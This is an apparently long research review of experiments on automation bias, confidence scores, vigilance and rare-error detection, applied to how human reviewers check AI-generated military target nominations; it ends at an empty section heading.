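In one experiment, students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" reported whether a soldier was present before the students answered. They knew that the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. Their error score was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The score comes from signal detection theory and is not simply the share of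 slides they got wrong. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports the same figures, gives the sample as 91 students, and finds the same pattern at all three levels of accuracy.

In the other experiments, students judged each slide before they saw the detector's verdict. At the end they chose whether to base a small reward on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

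Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the answers. They argue that people who see the machine's answer first use it as a shortcut and rely on it too much, while people who answer first rely on it too little. But the experiments also differed in what they measured. The first measured answers to individual slides, and the others measured a single choice about whose record should earn the reward. A student might take the detector's advice on many slides and still prefer to be rewarded for their own work. The effect of order is therefore unproven, but it is plausible enough to be a good reason not to assume that the cadets' 8.3 per cent would hold for reviewers who see the label before the image.

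The form of the advice also seems to matter. In a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, eighteen people matched weapons to targets with help from software of two levels of accuracy. When the more accurate software made a mistake, people's decisions suffered more if it had recommended what to do than if it had only organised the information. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that similarly concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action. A nomination is closer to a recommendation than to organised information because it states a conclusion.

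Telling people how reliable the machine is can help. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested a simulated aid that helped soldiers tell friends from enemies. Participants who were told its reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves. That information was true, unlike the description of the well-tested adviser in the West Point study.

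### Pilots and teachers with the evidence in view

Professionals also accept wrong answers that they have the means to check. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested pilots in a simulated engine emergency. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an electronic checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75 per cent did so even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same error, so the electronic checklist accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75.

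Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which the cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, yet virtually all shut the engine down. A cautious pilot might reasonably act on the warning before checking further, because a large airliner can usually fly on with one engine off, while a real fire may destroy the aircraft. In a strike, a cautious reviewer would check before acting, because a building hit by mistake cannot be restored.

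*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on professionals, from a test of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

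Teachers left a large part of the error in place whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or to the AI. If every teacher had left the 5 unchanged, the average distance from the fair mark would have been 3 points. In the harsh version, it was 1.38 points when the mark was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 when it was attributed to the AI. After statistical adjustment, this distance was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

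These averages do not show how many teachers accepted the wrong mark. A distance of 1.58 could mean that about half of them kept the 5 and the rest corrected it fully, or that everyone gave about 6.4. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, describes teachers as less likely to correct harsh AI marks, which goes slightly further than an average distance can show.

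Megalokonomou says in the same summary that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The statistical analysis gives this some support, because the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for much of the effect in the harsh version. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, and in both versions they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

The drone simulation offers some evidence that reviewers do not give a similar benefit of the doubt to software that labels someone an enemy. Participants who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first answered "enemy", which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to simulate killing. Students and online volunteers may feel that reluctance more strongly than staff whose job is to find targets.

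The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups may be due to chance. In the nine-country study, by contrast, the people with the most AI background were the least likely to change their answers. Confidence with technology is not the same as knowledge of AI, and neither study shows that it is enough to choose reviewers who are comfortable with computers.

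### Why the rates differ so widely

The experiments differ in three respects that would affect the results even if the participants were identical.

| Experiment | Means of checking | Machine's answer came | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Visible features of the aircraft | After the person's own | Right answers abandoned, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% of rounds for cadets, 18.2% for civilians |
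| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory only | After the person's own | Reversals when the robot disagreed, rightly or wrongly | 58.3% and 67.3% |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | A glimpse of the slide | Before the person's own | Error score when the aid was wrong | 0.27, against 0.13 when it was right |
| Mosier and colleagues | Cockpit indicators | Before the person's own | Pilots who shut down the wrong engine | 75%, against 25% with a traditional checklist |
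| Goulas and colleagues | A list of right and wrong answers | Before the person's own | Average distance from the fair mark, harsh version | 1.58 points, against 1.38 for a colleague's mark |

The choice of measure alone can double a figure, as with the cadets' 3.9 and 8.3 per cent. It can also reverse the impression a study gives. Someone who quotes only the drone simulation's reversal rates will overlook the times people were right to change their minds.

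People also accept a machine's wrong answer more often when they have less information to check it against. This would explain much of the gap between the cadets, who could compare an aircraft's features with what they had learned, and the drone-simulation participants, who no longer had anything to look at. The same pattern appears within the nine-country study, where people who did better in practice generally changed their answers less. A lack of information cannot explain the pilots' errors, because they were experts with working instruments. But they were handling an emergency, and pilots are trained to follow checklists. The teachers had an answer list and no emergency, yet their corrections still stopped well short of the fair mark on average. The effort of correcting a mark or label may be part of the reason.

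The accuracy of the machine probably matters too, but the evidence conflicts. The advice in the West Point study was wrong about half the time, and a fielded system that performed so badly would soon be withdrawn. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If so, experiments with poor advice will underestimate how often people accept the rare errors of a good system. The Fort Sill students, by contrast, relied too much on the detector whether it was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. But they learned its accuracy from a single statement at the start, whereas a targeting analyst would form an impression over months of use.

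### Over-trust or rejection of good advice?

Researchers draw two conclusions from this evidence. The first, held by Holbrook and colleagues and supported by the pilot experiments, is that over-trust is the main danger. In these studies, most people followed the machine even though they had been warned that it could err or had instruments that contradicted it.

The other conclusion is that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The West Point figures support this only weakly, for the reasons given above, but there is better evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which 67 per cent of students chose to ignore an aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people an X-ray screening task with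 simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. This suggests that some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to take advice from anyone.

People may also reject a machine's advice on some questions and accept it on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received a robot's advice often doubted that a computer could understand morality. One considered it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. An analyst with that attitude might dispute a software recommendation to strike a building yet accept the software's identification of it as a munitions store. The study's participants were explaining their own reactions, though, and people do not always know what influenced them.

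*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the widest survey of the field, partly supports the second conclusion. It pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, people could have matched it by accepting all its answers, so if they did worse, their overrides did more harm than good overall. But this comparison, like overall accuracy, usually gives every mistake the same weight.

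In target review, a wrongful strike is usually worse than a lost target, but rejecting the machine's advice can also lead to a wrongful strike. If the software correctly warns that a building is now a clinic and the analyst overrules it, the clinic can be struck.

The conditions of target review make reviewers more likely to trust the machine too much. Reviewers normally see the machine's answer before forming their own, the answer is presented as a conclusion, and some errors can't be detected from the file. Each of these features was associated with heavier reliance on the machine in at least one experiment. However, a skilled analyst checking a clear photograph of a vehicle may behave more like the cadets, or may reject correct labels because they trust their own judgement.

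How far serving staff differ from these participants is still largely unknown. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want to repeat it with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Earlier trials of soldiers using imperfect aids were small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), for example, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while an aid of varying reliability helped them tell friend from enemy. Experience could help or hinder error detection. Analysts who have watched a system fail may check it more carefully, but Jovchevski and colleagues note that in a later study by Mosier's team, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

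## What does a confidence score do to a reviewer's judgement?

The West Point cadets saw descriptions of an adviser's testing history, which did not indicate how likely any one answer was to be right. A confidence score gives such an indication for each item. Software might label one building "munitions store, 93%" and the next "munitions store, 58%". If wrong nominations tend to get low scores, reviewers can use the scores to decide which nominations to check most closely. But a high score on a wrong nomination can pull the reviewer's own estimate towards the machine's, and can also lead the reviewer to check less.

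### What a score of 90 per cent should mean

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of items that turn out to be right. For example, nine in ten nominations scored 90 per cent should be correct. Many systems' scores are not calibrated. Li and Steyvers (2026) point out in *Learning to Trust* that neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence.

Engineers can correct the scores if they have enough items with known answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether each of about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia was true, and calculated a raw score from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". They then sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of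 statements in its bin that were true.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If nine in ten nominations are right, software that gives every nomination a score of 90 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer learns nothing about which ones to doubt.

Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system is calibrated on test images, half of which show a missile launcher. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. The odds were even to begin with, so the evidence in the image has multiplied them by nine. In a district where only one candidate object in twenty is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 19, so a label that the system still scores at 90 per cent is right about 32 per cent of the time.

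Something similar may have happened in an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which veterinary radiologists were given an AI tool for reading X-rays of dogs. The tool flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60 per cent, but a panel of experts judged only 52 per cent of the flagged findings to be present. The researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays on which the experts disagreed, and they warned participants that the scores might not be true probabilities.

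New terrain, weather or camera heights can make the score even less reliable, because they change the images themselves. Snow may hide the edges that the software learned to use, or a higher camera may show a vehicle's roof where the training images showed its side. The software still calculates the score in the same way, so an unfamiliar image can receive a high one.

The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, also covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down for several missiles, it was right about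 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence implied a 90 per cent success rate. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

If the program had labelled 100 objects at that level of confidence, about 75 labels would have been wrong, compared with ten if the score had been calibrated. Simpson gave round figures and did not say how many images the test used, so his figures show only that the gap was very large. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that such failures occur when too many of the training images come from one type of sensor or viewpoint. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles, and researchers increasingly use artificial images to make up for the shortage.

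Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate a system using a sample of its scores and the correct answers, and can keep recalibrating it if conditions change slowly. A command that has just moved to a new front has no such sample from that front, where the weather can also change overnight.

### The pull on the reviewer's own estimate

Psychologists measure the pull of advice by how far a person moves towards it:

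weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If an analyst's count of the people in a building moves from twelve to eight after the software estimates five, the weight is (8 − 12) ÷ (5 − 12), or 0.57.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this pull on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct assessment. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally sensible to give independent, well-meant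 advice a weight of about 0.5, and that people typically give it only about 0.3. But the pull does harm when the advice is wrong and the person has no way of knowing.

A confidence score estimates how likely a label is to be right, rather than something in the image, but it can have a similar effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer as a percentage. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from those that fitted the cases. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77 per cent of cases with a fitting estimate and 45 per cent with a wrong one. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, against 4 for the fitting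 ones, so they did notice a problem, but this was not enough to protect them. Each number came with a sentence interpreting the risk, so the number may not have caused the whole effect.

A score can also change how the evidence looks without changing the decision. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a suspect's face beside three candidates that a program had supposedly found, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. On average, people rated the candidate with 98 as most similar to the suspect (4.2 out of 7, against 3.6 for 90 and 3.2 for 84). But when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three about equally often.

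The experiment's result offers limited reassurance, because 110 of the 149 participants named one of the three candidates, all of whom were presumably innocent. The experiment had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores contributed to these choices. No score was below 84, so participants may have taken all three candidates as strong matches. Most participants also failed a check on whether they remembered the details, which suggests that many paid little attention to the scores.

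Stewart and Kukucka built on a study of working fingerprint examiners by Dror and colleagues (2012). Fingerprint software searches a database and lists the closest prints, with the best match first, so the order indicates the machine's confidence even without a number. Dror's team inserted 3,680 lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. The examiners spent more time on the first print and were more likely to identify it wrongly as a match, even when the true match was further down. They were professionals who did not depend on the machine for evidence, since they had both prints in front of them. A reviewer who works through target nominations in order of confidence might make the same mistake.

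In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who compared pairs of faces. Some pairs were labelled "same person" or "different people", and the labels supposedly came from a computer or another human. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted them as a match 25 per cent of the time with the label "same person", 17 per cent with "different people" and 19 per cent with no label. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, at 1.24, 1.38 and 1.39 with overlapping margins of error. The labels had shifted the volunteers' thresholds, so that they could still see differences between the faces but needed more of them before they would contradict "same person".

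A reviewer can therefore accept an error with a confident label even after looking at the evidence against it on the screen. The label's influence also seems to grow as the evidence gets worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. The effect could be stronger in target review, because a man filmed from a drone at dusk is harder to recognise than most people in masks.

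### Looking less when the score is high

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to a score and how much work they did. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could open a web search with one click. They earned more for correct answers.

The participants gave the AI too little weight. When it put the probability above 69 per cent or below 33 per cent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers trace this mainly to overconfidence. Participants called some statements definitely false, and 29 per cent of those were true. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found a different cause among professional radiologists, who judged their own information roughly correctly but trusted the AI too little.

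The same participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement with an AI probability of 100 per cent than on one at 50 per cent. Some of that difference could arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. A second stage, with some 2,000 participants, controlled for this by hiding the probability for some statements. With the probability hidden, participants spent an average of about 48 seconds on a statement. Showing it cut the time by about seven seconds on statements that the AI rated more than 75 per cent likely to be true, but by only one second on those with middling probabilities.

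The two findings have opposite implications for confident errors. People who give the machine too little weight will reject more of these errors, along with more correct answers, while people who check less will miss errors that a search would have exposed. In the experiment, the reduced effort did little harm. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI rated less than 25 per cent likely to be true, where the researchers estimate that participants' own information pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. But they used a calibrated score, which by definition is rarely both confident and wrong. In target review, suppose analysts open a second source for 60 files in 100, and a high score reduces this by 40 per cent, to 36. They would then miss 24 more of every 100 errors that only the second source reveals.

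Reviewers may not notice that they are checking less. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The study suggests that the AI may have reassured them without prompting them to look at the image again. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI displayed high certainty. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. When an officer asks a reviewer how sure they are, the answer may therefore partly reflect the machine's score.

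A high score does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject confident AI judgements that accuse someone. Nominating an individual as a target is a kind of accusation, so some reviewers may resist it for that reason.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

The best-known medical experiment suggests that experience reduces automation bias, but that experienced reviewers are still seriously affected. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested category from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Two other studies also compare groups. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested junior and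 advanced trainees, and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings.

| Study | What the figures show | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right, then wrong | 80%, then 20% | 82%, then 46% |
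| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next step when the risk estimate was fitting, then wrong | 77%, then 45% | 91%, then 89% |
| Brain-scan study | Scans rated normal without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |

The AI's errors had almost no effect on the most experienced readers in the two smaller studies, but those in the mammography study misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The difference may be partly due to how the AI established its credibility. It may also be because the advanced trainees worked from written findings, which leave less to interpret than an image does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the mammography figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated and its error rate was 12 in 40. One finding still applies to target reviewers. After ten correct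 labels in a row, the readers' performance dropped steeply when the labels were wrong.

Experience with the particular system could help more than general experience, if reviewers learn what its scores are worth. Li and Steyvers had 200 people decide whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was most common. The dots were evenly split, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Their model of how people read a score *c* as a probability *v* that the AI is right is:

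log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. With the average starting values, *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, newcomers treat a displayed 50 per cent as 65 per cent and a displayed 90 per cent as 89 per cent, so they take high scores almost at face value.

One version of the AI was overconfident. People accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten of fifty rounds, but only 19 per cent in the last ten, because they had learned to demand a higher confidence score before accepting an answer. In another version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 per cent of the participants in that group failed to learn this pattern.

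This is encouraging, but the participants found out immediately after every answer whether the AI had been right. Targeting staff may wait months for that information or never get it. The overconfident AI still gave its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones, typically around 50 per cent against 88, so a stricter cut-off could separate them. If software gives both its errors and its correct labels 90 per cent, no cut-off will work, and the reviewer can only learn to ignore the score.

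### Hiding the score

The simplest remedy is to remove the score. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint service that is considering removing scores and shuffling the candidate list, but wants more research first. Telling reviewers to ignore a score they can see is probably not enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports an experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels despite being told to ignore them.

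In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Participants in his study had seen only a category, with no indication of how reliable each suggestion was.

The fact-checking experiment supports him where the score is calibrated. Participants were right 72.3 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's probability and 68.9 per cent when they did not. They did just as well, at 72.5 per cent, with a coarser score that had only three values, so distinguishing 91 from 94 per cent may add little. However, hiding the probability in this experiment also hid the AI's answer. A reviewer who sees "munitions store" without a score can still be swayed by that label, the effect that Howard and colleagues measured.

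Whether to show the score therefore depends on how well it identifies errors where the system is operating. If low scores pick out the errors, hiding the scores removes a useful warning. After an untested change of sensor or season, there is a good case for hiding the score until someone has checked a sample.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

Another remedy is to withhold the machine's answer and its score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which the reviewer may then revise. The Fort Sill experiments did not establish the effect of this order, but Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Eleven radiologists saw the dog X-rays and the AI's output together, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before the output appeared. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays.

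The AI's flags clearly affected the radiologists who saw them at once. They reported 20 per cent of the findings that the AI scored at 55 to 59 per cent, just below the cut-off for a flag, and 48 per cent of those it scored at 60 to 65 per cent. Radiologists who judged first reported 25 and 40 per cent. With the flags visible from the start, a few points of confidence on either side of the cut-off greatly changed how people treated a finding. The effect was weak for life-threatening conditions, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those.

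Judging first did little to improve accuracy. On the findings where the experts' answers were most reliable, radiologists who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94 per cent against 96. With so few radiologists, the four-point gain could be due to chance. Of the earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found that judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice and another found no difference.

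Having people judge before they see the AI's output appears to work mainly by making them ignore it. Those who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the output, or about 5 per cent of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also had people answer first, found that each extra point of confidence in the first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Its participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time with the AI's answer in view, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. In target review, this reluctance to change an answer would help when the software nominates the wrong target, but not when it correctly warns that a building is now a clinic.

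Having reviewers judge before they see the label does not seem to slow them down. The radiologists who judged first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, against 152 for the others, although individuals varied too much for a firm conclusion. A bigger obstacle in targeting is that an analyst who receives a photograph of a warehouse can guess that the software nominated it as a target, even with the label hidden. A command could prevent this by mixing in photographs of buildings that the software did not nominate, but this would create extra work.

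### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

When reviewers are short of time, it seems sensible for them to focus on the items where the machine's prediction is least certain. Agarwal and colleagues tested this. Their best policy let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, and sent the rest to people. Accuracy rose from 72.3 to 74.9 per cent, because people no longer overruled high-certainty answers that were mostly right. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

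The policy depends on calibration, and it counts every mistake as equally bad. Even when the scores are calibrated, it leaves all the confident errors unchecked. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and people review only those with the lower of two scores:

| Score | Nominations | Reviewed by a person? | Wrong if the scores are calibrated | Wrong if the top score is right only 25% of the time |
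|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | No | 40 | 600 |
| 70% | 200 | Yes | 60 | 60 |

A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors in the files they read would find 40 of the 100 errors by reading every file, but only 24 by reading just the doubtful files, which contain 60. To find 40 in the doubtful files, they would have to catch two-thirds of the errors there, which may be possible because they have five times as long for each file. They would still miss the 40 errors in the files they didn't read.

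The last column shows what would happen if the top scores became as unreliable as those in the Air Force trial. 600 wrong nominations would go unreviewed, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect it, because the 200 files in their queue would look the same as before. Giving high-scoring nominations a quick look and low-scoring ones a full review has the same weakness to a smaller degree. A cut-off score can also determine which people or objects are nominated at all, as reportedly happened with Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza.

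Random checks of the high-confidence nominations would reduce the danger. A reviewer who fully examined twenty of the 800 would expect to find one error if the scores were calibrated, and about fifteen if nominations with the top score were right only a quarter of the time. Twenty files are enough to expose a failure on that scale, provided the evidence to judge them exists. They would not show which of the other 780 were wrong, so the command would have to stop relying on the score and have people review all of them.

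## Does checking get worse with long shifts, rare errors and time pressure?

Most of the experiments so far were short, and in many of them the machine was often wrong. A reviewer on duty may check nominations for a whole shift, find nearly all of them correct and have little time for each. Each of these conditions can lower the detection rate. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from other kinds of work, and it is stronger for rare errors than for long shifts.

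### Long shifts

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. The hand made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, and sessions usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*.

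The volunteers missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. It reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think sustained attention is hard work that gradually uses up a limited mental resource. Others blame monotony, which lets the mind wander.

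A third explanation is that people become less willing to report what they see. A volunteer who expects many double jumps and sees few will want to be more certain before pressing the button. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that attributes much of this reluctance to people learning how rare the signals are. In target review, an analyst who has found no faults in the first hour might need stronger doubts to reject a file in the second.

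Studies have not settled whether sensitivity (d′) falls or people only become stricter about what they report. A 1977 summary of about 30 studies, half of them from industry, found that thresholds consistently became stricter, while sensitivity seldom fell. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions it examined. Critics replied in 2016 that some of those falls could be artefacts. If people already raise hardly any false alarms, the false-alarm rate has no room to drop, so a stricter threshold lowers only the detection rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens, and that spells of inattention can have the same effect, but think it would be wrong to dismiss every measured loss of sensitivity.

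The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who has correctly learned that errors are rare has no reason to expect more of them after a break.

Mackworth's signal also lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners look at images that stay in view until they choose to move on. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A long shift may therefore affect an analyst checking a still photograph less than one watching live video, who has only a few seconds to notice a child crossing a yard.

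The closest experiment to target review is by Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones. In one task, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The students had 20 seconds to confirm or change each recommendation. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 87 per cent for the other.

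With the less accurate software, the students' accuracy held up for 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its level in the first 15 minutes. It recovered completely in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. With the more accurate software, the decline was smaller and shorter. On an easier task, counting green diamonds, accuracy held up better in the second hour.

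Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine tank photographs, so a few hard ones could have caused some of the dips. But the full recovery at the end suggests that the students had tired of the task rather than lost the ability to do it.

On the tank task, students relied on the software less as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy warranted, and by the end they agreed less often than they should have. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that judging the software is an extra job, which tired people drop. The students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes. In target review, the effect of an unopened file depends on whether a nomination goes forward when nobody objects.

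It is uncertain how much of this happens in real jobs. Wohleber and colleagues cite sceptics who observe that people who monitor systems for a living often get breaks, and that laboratory displays are unusually dull and give people little control. Others argue that automation is making real jobs more like the laboratory by turning operators into monitors. Two earlier drone simulations support both views. In one, people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. In a follow-up, the decline disappeared when people could click the mouse to destroy each threat they detected.

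Reviewers who open sources, phone colleagues and write up objections have more varied work than someone watching a clock. Confirming a stream of labels is much closer to what the students did in the simulation.

### Rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial X-ray images of baggage for targets. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

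People reliably miss more targets when targets are rare, and this includes trained radiologists and security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, although some of those misses probably occurred because the images were difficult.

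When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or fall into a habit of pressing the "nothing here" button. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

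For a target reviewer, the rare item is a wrong nomination. The comparison with baggage screening is imperfect because a screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, while a fault in a target file could be an old date, a misread vehicle or a phone that has changed hands. Reviewers who don't know what form the error will take may be even more likely to stop looking early.

### Reliable software and inattention

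People can also stop checking because the machine has been dependable. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered, managed fuel and watched software that monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability changed every ten minutes, but 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the software did not have this problem.

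Researchers call it complacency when reviewers check reliable software less, but this can be a sensible way to divide their attention. A reviewer who also answers messages and prepares briefings will tend to spend less time on tasks that seem to be going well, and has little reason to recheck the output of software that has been working steadily.

It is unclear how many correct answers in a row it takes before reviewers check less carefully. In the mammography experiment, radiologists did badly on wrong suggestions after ten correct ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave people three AI suggestions that were either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people treated the next seven. Neither experiment resembles months of work with the same system.

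### What happens when the software improves

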